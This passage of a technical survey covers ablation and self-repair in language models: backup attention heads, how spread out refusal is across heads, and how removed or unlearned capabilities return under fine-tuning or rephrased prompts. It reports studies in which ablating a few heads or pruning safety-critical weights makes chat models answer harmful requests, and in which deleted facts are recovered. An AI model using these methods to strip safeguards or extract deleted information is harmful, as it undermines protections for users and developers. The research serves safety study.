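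Ablating all of $S$ at once also detects backups that compensate only when several components are ablated together. For example, a head might stay inactive when only one name mover is ablated but compensate when all three are. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would miss such a head and would take 567 runs over the prompts instead of 283. On IOI, the joint test was also slightly more accurate.

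### Recovering the IOI backups

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidates. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation of each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
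| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation of each head after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (growth between the two) | 0.941 |

These figures use zero ablation. Switching to mean ablation raised the score of the ordinary one-at-a-time ranking to 0.753, so part of its weakness came from using zero as the replacement value. But the switch also raised the score of conditional co-ablation, to 0.974.

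An ROC-AUC of 0.941 slightly overstates how useful the method is to someone editing the model, who removes only the top-ranked heads. Four of the eight documented backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference put all eight in the top twenty, but the ratio becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero.

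To test whether any comparable damage would have exposed the same heads, the researchers sampled 5,000 random trios of heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in output and depth in the network. Removing these trios instead gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on starting with the right components, though not on having all of them. Starting with one name mover was enough for a score of 0.94, whereas adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

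Testing methods against the documented labels risks circularity because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers. This favors any method that compares the model before and after that ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five dormant heads, using only attention patterns and direct effects in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.444.

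A high rank does not prove that a head sustains the behavior. To test this, the researchers repeated their freezing experiment with the method's top eight heads in place of the documented backups, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. However, freezing detects every kind of compensation, not only backups. Freezing heads ranked by their change in direct effect lowered the logit difference by 1.62, and this list repeatedly included the copy-suppression head, which works against the behavior.

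Measurements on the intact model can also do more to identify backup heads than the comparison with single-head scores suggests. Backup heads tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, almost as good as conditional co-ablation, and required no ablation. This does not contradict the proof, because the ranking uses a relation between heads. But when the researchers ablated the top eight heads from each list along with the name movers, the co-activation list reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than the conditional co-ablation list did. Co-activation may therefore be a way to find candidate backups with little compute, which ablation can then test.

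### Eight further models

No other model has a documented list of backups to check against, so the wider tests measured damage to induction, the ability to continue a sequence of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. In each of eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used conditional co-ablation to choose ten more. Ablating all fourteen did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as ablating the same four plus ten random heads.

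Random heads are a weak comparison. Ten heads chosen by single-head ablation did more damage than the heads the method chose in three of the eight models, and the best gradient-based score averaged slightly higher than the method across model families. The method's large advantage on IOI has therefore not appeared consistently in other models. Either induction has fewer dormant backups than name copying, or its backups are active enough in the intact model to be found with simpler scores.

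In a separate test, the researchers removed different parts of GPT-2 Small's circuits, then froze candidate heads one by one. Growth agreed with the amount of repair each head provided in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. Growth is therefore a useful hint about which heads compensate, but it doesn't reliably show how much each one contributes.

### How redundant is refusal?

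Nobody wants to remove IOI or induction. Refusal of harmful requests is closer to the behaviors that people edit, although developers want to keep it. Researchers ablate refusal to learn how secure it is, and their results appear to conflict.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ablated each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B separately. None of these ablations lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, although a check confirmed that they changed the model's logits. Removing a whole attention layer in the middle of the network also left refusal at 100%. Removing the first attention layer, or all attention layers, ended the refusals only because the model produced gibberish. A check on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium also found no single component whose removal selectively ended refusal.

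In Llama-2-7b-chat, by contrast, one attention head seemed to matter a lot. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored every head by how much ablating it changed the model's response to a harmful request. Disabling the highest-scoring head raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ablating attention heads in groups. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly each wrote along the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average residual stream on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. In four chat models with roughly 800 to 1,000 heads each, ablating about 50 of the top-ranked heads substantially increased harmful answers.

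Much of the conflict comes from the type of ablation. Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in two ways. One made a head's attention uniform, so that it still added a blend of all earlier tokens to the residual stream. The other scaled the head's output to nearly zero. When they disabled a single head chosen for a whole set of requests, uniform attention raised the share of harmful answers by 63 and 58 percentage points on two test sets, while scaling changed it by +1 and −1.

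Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads work by picking out the harmful parts of a request, which uniform attention prevents. Li and Janson's distinction between deleting information and spoofing later layers suggests another explanation. A head that writes a bland average may signal to later layers that the request is harmless, whereas a head that writes nothing would leave other heads free to trigger refusal. If so, the experiment shows that one corrupted head can override refusal, but not that refusal depends on that head. The published results fit both explanations.

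The effect also depends on how many heads are removed together. Zhou and colleagues also chose heads separately for each request. Scaling down one of these heads raised Llama-2's harmful answers by only 7 and 3 points on the two test sets, but scaling down three raised them by 32 and 41. On this measure, Llama-2 looks much more like Kwon's Qwen model, which depends little on any one head but considerably on a few together.

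Kwon describes refusal as distributed and redundant. The single-head sweep is consistent with that, but it would have given the same result if attention heads had nothing to do with refusal, just as $B$ and $N$ look alike in the toy model. Removing a whole layer ablates its heads jointly, but the IOI backups are spread over three layers. A direct test of redundancy would apply Huang and colleagues' method, removing heads from several layers together, to the model Kwon studied.

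The effect of ablation also differs between models. Vicuna-7b, built from the same base model as Llama-2-7b-chat, gave harmful answers 27% of the time before Zhou and colleagues disabled its top head and 55% of the time after. Training also affects how much refusal depends on a few heads. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models with heads randomly switched off, harmful answers rose much more gradually as they ablated more heads.

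The measure of behavior can also hide an ablation's effect. Kwon counted refusal phrases, starting from a rate of 100%. Ablating a head could weaken refusal considerably without making the model comply with any request, and the count would stay the same. Huang and colleagues used another model to judge whether answers were harmful, and found a different problem in Qwen-7B-Chat. With 50 heads ablated, it gave no vague replies like "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". With 150 ablated, 36% of its replies were of this kind, and with 200, 46%. A judge of harmfulness would rate such replies as safe, and a phrase count might record them as refusals, although the model is only confused.

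Internal measures have the opposite weakness, because a head can contribute to a refusal signal without being necessary for refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that most heads contribute little to the directions associated with refusal, while a small subset contributes much more. For refusals due to missing knowledge, ablating the relevant heads usually weakened the signal more than ablating random heads did. But those experiments measured the signal, and a weaker signal may still be strong enough for the model to refuse.

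The methods also disagree on which heads matter. In Llama-2, Huang and colleagues found the critical heads mostly in the middle and later layers, but they report that Zhou and colleagues' method finds them mainly in early layers. Zhou and colleagues' own results also varied, as the top ten heads under uniform attention hardly overlapped with the top ten under scaling. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that instead suppress refusal, and scaling down 3% of them cut harmful outputs to below 10%.

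Attention heads may also be the wrong unit to ablate. A behavior that looks spread out over heads could still be concentrated in a few MLP neurons or sparse-autoencoder features, which are patterns that a separate network learns to extract from a model's activations. Kwon did not test either. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) ablates sets of such features to isolate their role in refusal.

### Re-scoring after each removal

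Anyone trying to remove a behavior should measure the remaining components again after each removal, because the ranking from the intact model is then out of date. Zhou and colleagues do this in their search for groups of heads. The search starts with an empty group. At each step, it scores every remaining head with the current group ablated, then adds the highest-scoring head. Conditional co-ablation can work the same way if each newly found backup is added to the primary set.

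How to rank heads depends on the aim. Ranking by remaining effect suits an editor, who has no reason to care whether a head was important all along, but heads with large effects often serve many purposes. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight heads with the largest remaining effect, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed over three times as much as when they chose the eight heads whose effect had grown the most.

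Conditional co-ablation takes little compute for attention heads. One round over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU, using 48 prompts. Later rounds can reuse the measurements from the intact model, which halves the work, so removing 50 heads one at a time would take about two and a half hours. Models have far more neurons than heads, so a round over neurons would take correspondingly longer.

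Testing ablations also takes more compute when the behavior unfolds over whole sentences. IOI can be measured from the logits for one token, but checking whether a model has refused usually requires generating an answer. Zhou and colleagues estimated that generating answers for every ablated head would take about 850 GPU-hours. They used a proxy instead, scoring heads by changes in the model's internal representation of harmful requests, which took only 6 GPU-hours.

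Repeated re-scoring and ablation can also damage the model before removing the behavior. Zhou and colleagues found that harmful answers peaked at about three ablated heads, then declined because the model began to write nonsense, not because refusal recovered. Anyone editing the model this way therefore has to track its performance on unrelated text in every round, and may have to stop while some backups remain.

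The rule can also miss backups, for the same reason as in the toy model. Suppose that two backups, $B_1$ and $B_2$, can each fully replace the primary set $P$. After $P$ is removed, ablating $B_1$ changes nothing because $B_2$ compensates, and vice versa. Both get a growth score of zero, so repeating the scan never adds either to the list. Finding them requires ablating candidates in pairs or larger groups. The 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small form 9,870 pairs, and the number of larger groups soon becomes unmanageable. A list with no positive scores left is therefore weaker evidence than a test of the behavior itself.

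All of these scores are also computed on a model with fixed weights. Gong and colleagues did no training, so their method can find a head that already copies names when the name movers are missing, but not one that could learn to do so within a few steps of fine-tuning.

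## How ablated capabilities return under fine-tuning

Self-repair happens with the weights fixed, so later components can compensate only in ways they already could. Fine-tuning removes this limit by changing the weights. Each training step adjusts them slightly to lower the loss on the training data, so training tends to rebuild an ablated behavior if that behavior would lower the loss.

### Four ways back

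In its simplest form, gradient descent updates every weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small positive number, the learning rate. A weight that pruning set to zero follows the same rule. Its gradient depends on the activation coming in and the error at its output, not on its own value, so the weight usually starts to move at the first step. This is regrowth.

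An exception is a neuron whose input and output weights are both zeroed. Suppose a neuron adds $v\,\phi(u \cdot x)$ to the residual stream, where $\phi$ is a fixed function with $\phi(0) = 0$. The gradient for $v$ is proportional to $\phi(u \cdot x)$, and the gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$. If pruning zeroes both $u$ and $v$, both gradients are zero, and fine-tuning cannot change either weight vector unless the neuron has a bias term. If pruning zeroes only $v$, fine-tuning can restore the neuron.

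Training can also strengthen a backup. In the earlier toy model, ablating the primary set $P$ raises the slope of the output with respect to the backup $B$ from 0 to 1. Every training example that needs the behavior therefore strengthens $B$, whereas before the ablation such examples produced no gradient for $B$.

If there is no backup, training can restore the capability by slightly changing components that compute something similar. If an edit left the original mechanism in place and added a suppressor to cancel it, training only has to weaken the suppressor. Ablation alone doesn't add a suppressor, but the many unlearning methods that work by training the model may add one.

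### Holding the zeros in place

An experimenter can rule out regrowth by holding the pruned weights at zero. Let $M$ be a mask with 0 for every pruned weight and 1 for every other, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication entry by entry. The update becomes

$$W \leftarrow M \odot \left(W - \eta\,\nabla_W L\right).$$

As with a gate, a fixed mask keeps the ablated part off during training, so any recovery must be rerouting through other components. If the mask is free, the pruned weights can train again, and one way to check for regrowth is to zero them again after training. If the behavior survives, other components now produce it.

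Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, note that setting the gradients of pruned weights to zero is not enough to keep a mask fixed with Adam, a common optimizer. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so a weight can move even when its current gradient is zero. The researchers therefore also reset the pruned weights to zero after each update.

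LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning, creates a different problem. It freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, $P$ and $Q$, whose product it adds to the original. The zeros stay frozen, but the product can put new values in the same positions. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which tests whether pruned reasoning models can recover without their zeroed weights, prevents this by masking the product:

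$$\widetilde W = \widehat W + s\,(PQ \odot \Omega),$$

where $\widehat W$ is the pruned matrix, $s$ is a scaling factor and $\Omega$ is 1 only where $\widehat W$ is nonzero.

Some methods of pruning networks to save memory keep zeroed weights trainable so that useful ones can return, as *Rethinking Weight Decay For Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (2020) describes. In a related case from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on corrupted data, which damaged its ability to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. After they retrained it on clean data for three epochs (passes through the data), an attention head and an MLP in layer 9 resumed their original roles. Those weights had never been zero, though, and may have kept traces of what they used to do.

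### Pruning half the neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) directly tested whether a pruned concept comes back. They fine-tuned small models for three epochs to label words that name people, places or organizations. They then ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, a measure they call concept saliency. (Judging by their numbering, these neurons are entries in each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons.) They set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task for eight epochs.

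The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect performance. Each score is an average over three runs.

| F1, all types of name | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
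| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of the ability after ablation and regained nearly all of it within two epochs of fine-tuning. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then rose to 0.941.

Lo and colleagues then looked for the neurons that responded most to place names in the retrained models. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of these neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Some neurons responded to both new and old content. One in layer 5 originally responded most to tokens such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top five tokens included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" was in the top five again. They conclude that models move pruned concepts to earlier layers and to neurons that already held similar content.

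The scores show that performance recovered, but the evidence on which neurons took up the concept is weaker. Saliency is a neuron's rank within one model. Pruning removed the highest-ranked neurons, which were concentrated in the last layers, so neurons in earlier layers would have moved up the ranking even if they had learned nothing. One neuron that had responded to "Homer" and "39" came to respond to "Lumpur" and "Hampshire", but Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link to similar earlier content.

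It is also unclear whether the pruned neurons regrew. The method applies the mask once, before retraining, and has no step that holds the pruned weights at zero afterward. Diagrams of the retrained models still show the pruned neurons in black, and one caption describes them as inactive, which suggests that the capability was rerouted through other neurons. The pruned weights' values after retraining would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

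The retraining data are a bigger problem. DistilBERT originally learned the task in three epochs on about 15,000 sentences, and the pruned model then had two epochs of retraining on the same sentences. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore be new learning. An experimenter could test this by pruning the same neurons from a model that had never learned the task, training both models, and comparing how quickly they learn. DistilGPT2 certainly learned something new, because it finished well above its score before pruning.

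In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons as a control did far more harm than removing the half most associated with place names. This casts doubt on the ranking, because removing the neurons that the task depends on should hurt more than removing random ones. Lo and colleagues treat the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid relearning is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model also started from a much lower score.

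Pruning also damaged more than the chosen concept. Removing DistilBERT's place-name neurons destroyed its recognition of names in general, and removing its person-name neurons did the same, lowering overall F1 from 0.938 to 0.037. The experiment shows that a small model can quickly relearn a task after losing half its neurons, but it provides little evidence about whether pruning had removed the specific concept.

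### Deleting neurons and layers outright

More recent experiments use larger models and delete components entirely, so no zeroed weights remain for fine-tuning to change. The researchers usually want a smaller model that still works, so they want the abilities to return.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, deleted up to 35% of the MLP neurons in Qwen models specialized in math or code, starting with those least specific to the specialty. They then fine-tuned the models for two epochs on at least 7,000 examples of the same kind of task.

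| Accuracy (%) | Original | 35% of neurons deleted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7 billion parameters | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Math, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

After the neurons that mattered least to the task were deleted, rerouting restored between 43% and 59% of the lost accuracy. When Siam and colleagues instead deleted the 10% most specific to the task, accuracy fell to nearly zero, while performance on reading questions and everyday dialogue held fairly steady. That is close to what someone removing a behavior would want, but they report no retraining of those models, so it is unknown how much accuracy would have returned.

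Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Math and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program) collapsed in all four. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on mixed data, using 1 million tokens in some runs and 4.48 million in others. The table gives each score as a fraction of the original model's score.

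| Model | Function calling: after deletion | 1M tokens | 4.48M tokens | Math: after deletion | 1M tokens | 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Function calling came back much faster than math, perhaps partly because much of what broke was formatting. After the deletion, a program could parse only 6% of Llama's function calls and none of Qwen's, so the models may still have known which function to call even when they scored zero.

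The training data again taught the missing skills directly. It included function-calling examples and math problems from the training half of the benchmark used to measure recovery, with answers written by the original model. In Qwen, at least, refusal did not fully return when fine-tuning targeted only other abilities. The original model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included refusals reproduced this pattern, but after fine-tuning on a mixture without refusals, the model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

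Short training runs can also make slow recovery look like no recovery. Dhoka and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 300,000 tokens to predict how far each ability would recover. For math, the curves predicted gains of at most 0.10 in Qwen and 0.04 in SmolLM2, but the longer training brought them to 0.29 and 0.34. *PASER* (2025), which studies how to choose data for repairing pruned models, reports that once pruning has effectively removed the pathways behind an ability, the ability improves little whatever data is used. The math results suggest caution before concluding that an ability has been lost in this way.

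The size of the initial drop doesn't reliably predict performance after fine-tuning either. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, notes that fine-tuning can erase large differences between pruning methods seen immediately after pruning.

### Freezing the weights behind refusal

A fixed mask constrains only the pruned weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed that freezing a subset of weights can achieve little, although they froze weights they wanted to keep.

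They began by finding the weights behind refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat. Each weight got a score of

$$\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss on refusals would change if that weight were zero. They then excluded weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions. Zeroing less than 3% of all weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

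In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the intact model on a few harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. Even harmless examples can weaken refusal, so they froze the most safety-critical weights to prevent this.

| Share of weights frozen | Harmful requests answered after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
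| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half the model made no difference. Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism, but the experiment did not trace any. The old mechanism could also stop responding to harmful requests without any new pathway forming, because changes in earlier layers can alter the inputs to its frozen weights.

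A result from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) fits this explanation. Fine-tuning the same model on ten examples that gave it a new identity led it to answer 99.80% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six to 1.15%. Six of the model's 32 layers hold far fewer weights than Wei and colleagues froze in their most extreme run. But freezing all the bottom layers also keeps the next layer's input unchanged, which freezing scattered weights does not. The two studies used different training examples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

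Other researchers also disagree about freezing. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) says it is effective for baseline safety but limits what the model can learn, while *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites evidence that freezing sparse safety regions is insufficient.

Wei and colleagues' result is discouraging for someone removing a behavior, because pruned weights that stay at zero are also frozen, and the rest of the model can change around them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) relies on this to strengthen refusal. It prunes important safety neurons so that fine-tuning forms new ones.

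### Suppressors that an edit adds

Unlearning methods usually train a model to stop giving certain answers instead of ablating components, which may leave the original mechanism in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this problem in small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. The model could succeed by counting the old letter and adding that number.

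They call such an addition a wrapper. The old ability seemed gone, but pruning a few weights or neurons often brought it back, as did a few steps of training on the original task. Here ablation restored a behavior because the ablated components were hiding it.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for something similar in Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. They made the models unlearn facts about celebrities, then estimated how much each neuron supported or opposed the forgotten answer. If $h$ is a neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, the estimate is

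$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron with a positive $A$ supports the answer, and one with a negative $A$ opposes it. Erasing a fact should mainly reduce the positive values. In most methods tested, the negative values grew in magnitude by more than the positive values shrank. Yang, Kim and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and found them mostly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a head attends to.

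They also built a method, SSIUU, that penalizes growth in negative influence during unlearning. To compare it with existing methods, they retrained each unlearned model on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest, so the retraining data did not contain the answers. In separate runs, they retrained on 1,000 Alpaca instructions unrelated to the facts.

| Forgotten facts answered correctly (%) | Llama, after retraining on 10% of the facts | Llama, after Alpaca | Qwen, after retraining on 10% of the facts | Qwen, after Alpaca |
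|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (trains the model to predict the facts badly) | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference (also trains on facts to keep) | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| NPO (trains against the unwanted answers) | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

The recovery looks larger than it was because all of these scores started at 0, which happened only because the researchers kept just the questions that the unlearned model got wrong. The questions had three options, so guessing would get about 33% right. Any retraining that made the model's answers more random would therefore raise its score towards 33% without restoring any knowledge. Each figure is also the best score obtained at any point during retraining, across three learning rates.

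By that standard, gradient ascent clearly failed to erase the facts, since both models recovered well over a third of the answers they had not seen in retraining. Even retraining on Alpaca's unrelated instructions brought back answers in Qwen, though most of the other Alpaca results are no better than guessing.

A second test used facts about fictional authors, which the models had learned by fine-tuning, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. After unlearning by gradient ascent, retraining Llama on 10% of the forgotten facts raised its score on the rest from 19.5 to 48.7, compared with 90.4 before unlearning. After unlearning with SSIUU, the same retraining raised the score from 17.8 to 31.8. This suggests that SSIUU also left some of the facts recoverable, though some of the gain may have come from relearning how such answers are phrased. Retraining on Alpaca instead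 raised the scores by only a few points, whichever unlearning method was used.

The suppressor explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The estimate $A$ describes only the effect of small changes, and Yang, Kim and colleagues did not ablate the suspected suppressors to see whether the facts came back, as Jain and colleagues did with their wrappers. Yang, Kim and colleagues did find further support in predictions read from the model's middle and late layers. After gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one only about 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected if the model no longer contained the facts. Kaleem's suppressed models showed a similar pattern. With SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

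### Recovery from unrelated data

When a model recovers forgotten material after fine-tuning on data that never mention it, fresh learning can't explain the recovery. This makes it better evidence of suppression than recovery after fine-tuning on the material itself, but it still requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with benign data that contain none of the target examples and a reference model retrained without the forgotten data. Unlearned models tended to recover the target after benign fine-tuning, which the reference model ideally should not do.

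*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a reason why forgotten answers can return. Training on one example changes the model's predictions on other texts, and the effect is larger when the predictions for both depend on the weights in similar ways. Training on a related topic can therefore move the model back towards forgotten answers even if the data doesn't contain them. The theory applies to knowledge added by fine-tuning, not to knowledge from pretraining.

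Fine-tuning on data less related to the removed knowledge seems to restore less of it. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on Wikipedia text and tested them on hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The models still scored well below their original levels.

None of these experiments ablated anything. Studies that retrain on unrelated data usually start with models that unlearned through training, and pruning studies usually retrain on the task they measure, so there is little evidence on whether ablated capabilities return after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Dhoka and colleagues came close to providing this evidence. They fine-tuned their damaged models on one kind of data at a time, with as few as 30,000 tokens, and tested all six abilities after each run. But they present these runs mainly through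 fitted curves, which do not show directly whether function calling, for example, returned without function-calling examples.

### Networks that did not recover

Chen and colleagues found a case in which image classifiers did not recover after retraining. They trained networks for 50 epochs, ranked all weights by absolute value, and set one tenth of the ranking to zero. They held those weights at zero and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The networks recovered, and some became more accurate than before, except when the deleted tenth contained the largest weights.

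The extent of their failure is less clear. According to the abstract, accuracy was 10% to 20% below the baseline. According to the results section, two of the networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, fell to about 10% accuracy on a dataset with ten classes, which is chance level, and stayed there. Deleting smaller ranges of weights showed that the damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Deleting the other large weights allowed nearly full recovery.

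This looks like general damage. The networks had only one task and lost all ability to do it, so the experiment could not show that one ability disappeared while others survived. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may simply have lost capacity. But 90% of the weights remained, which should be enough to learn to classify better than chance, even from scratch.

A more mundane possible explanation is that the ranking included the learned scales by which ResNets multiply each internal channel. These scales usually stay near 1, while most other weights are much smaller. They make up about 0.04% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 0.1% in ResNet-50, so they would fall in or near the critical band. The paper excludes biases from its ranking but does not mention the scales. Holding them at zero would stop all information about the image from passing through the network, and retraining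 could not help. LeNet, the only network tested without such scales in its standard form, lost accuracy but stayed above chance.

Language models have similar weak points. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies a handful of neurons whose removal ruins a model's overall language ability, whereas masking 1,000 neurons elsewhere impairs it only mildly. Removing these neurons would also stop a model from giving harmful answers, because it could no longer give coherent ones.

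## How prompts recover what an edit removed

Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights. If a new prompt brings a behavior back, the edited model could already produce it, unless the prompt supplied what was missing.

How a prompt can recover a removed behavior depends on the edit. An ablation acts on every input. If a gate holds a head at zero, no prompt can reactivate it, and the behavior can return only through other components. Many other edits have effects that depend on the input. They change the response to particular questions or train the model to bypass a mechanism that stays in place, so a prompt may still reach the original mechanism. Most of the measurements below come from these input-dependent edits, so they apply only partly to ablation.

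### Why rephrasing can get around an edit

ROME and MEMIT, two common methods for changing single facts, rewrite weights in one or a few MLP layers. They treat each layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations form a key $k$, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into the layer's output, $Wk$. To edit a fact, a researcher finds the key $k^*$ that a question about the fact produces, chooses an output $v^*$ that leads to the desired answer, and solves for a new matrix $W'$ with $W'k^* = v^*$ that changes the outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. For any other key $k$, the edited layer then gives

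$$W'k = Wk + \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*),$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. For the original question the fraction is 1, and the edit takes full effect. A rephrased question has a somewhat different key. If its fraction is 0.4, it gets only 40% of the correction, and the old answer may still win.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, measured how often deleted facts can be recovered. They used ROME on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, to delete 587 facts one at a time, training the model to answer "dummy" instead. On the original questions, the edits achieved 99.6% of their possible effect. They then tried to extract each fact, and counted an attempt as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates. They reasoned that a phone number is hardly private if someone can narrow it down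 to, for example, ten possibilities.

Rephrasing the question recovered 29% of the deleted facts. Reading predictions from the model's intermediate layers, which requires access to its internals, recovered 38%. The deleted answer often ranked high in the middle layers and disappeared only near the last ones, as one would expect if the edit had suppressed the fact.

Some of these successes may be luck, since twenty guesses at a country will often include Spain. The main results don't include a success rate for a model that never knew the facts. A single guess still recovered 18% from the intermediate layers, which is less likely to be luck.

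Patil and colleagues also tried other ways of deleting the facts with ROME:

| What the edit trains the model to do | Recovered from top intermediate predictions (%) | Recovered from changes between layers (%) | Recovered by rephrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Give the true answer a low probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
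| Keep the true answer out of the top intermediate predictions | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Make intermediate predictions as uncertain as possible | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Give the true answer a low probability on paraphrases too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 |

The last row is the most discouraging because including paraphrases in the edit protected against rephrasing only when the attack used exactly the same paraphrases. A more aggressive edit lowered the recovery rate but also reduced accuracy on neighboring facts by 27.8 points.

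The format of a question may matter as much as its wording, which is one reason to also test edited facts with multiple-choice questions.

### Examples in the context

Language models can pick up a task from examples or explanations in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this lets a user restore removed knowledge without touching the weights. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the edited one and $\hat X$ the removed material, the right context could make

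$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{context} + \hat X).$$

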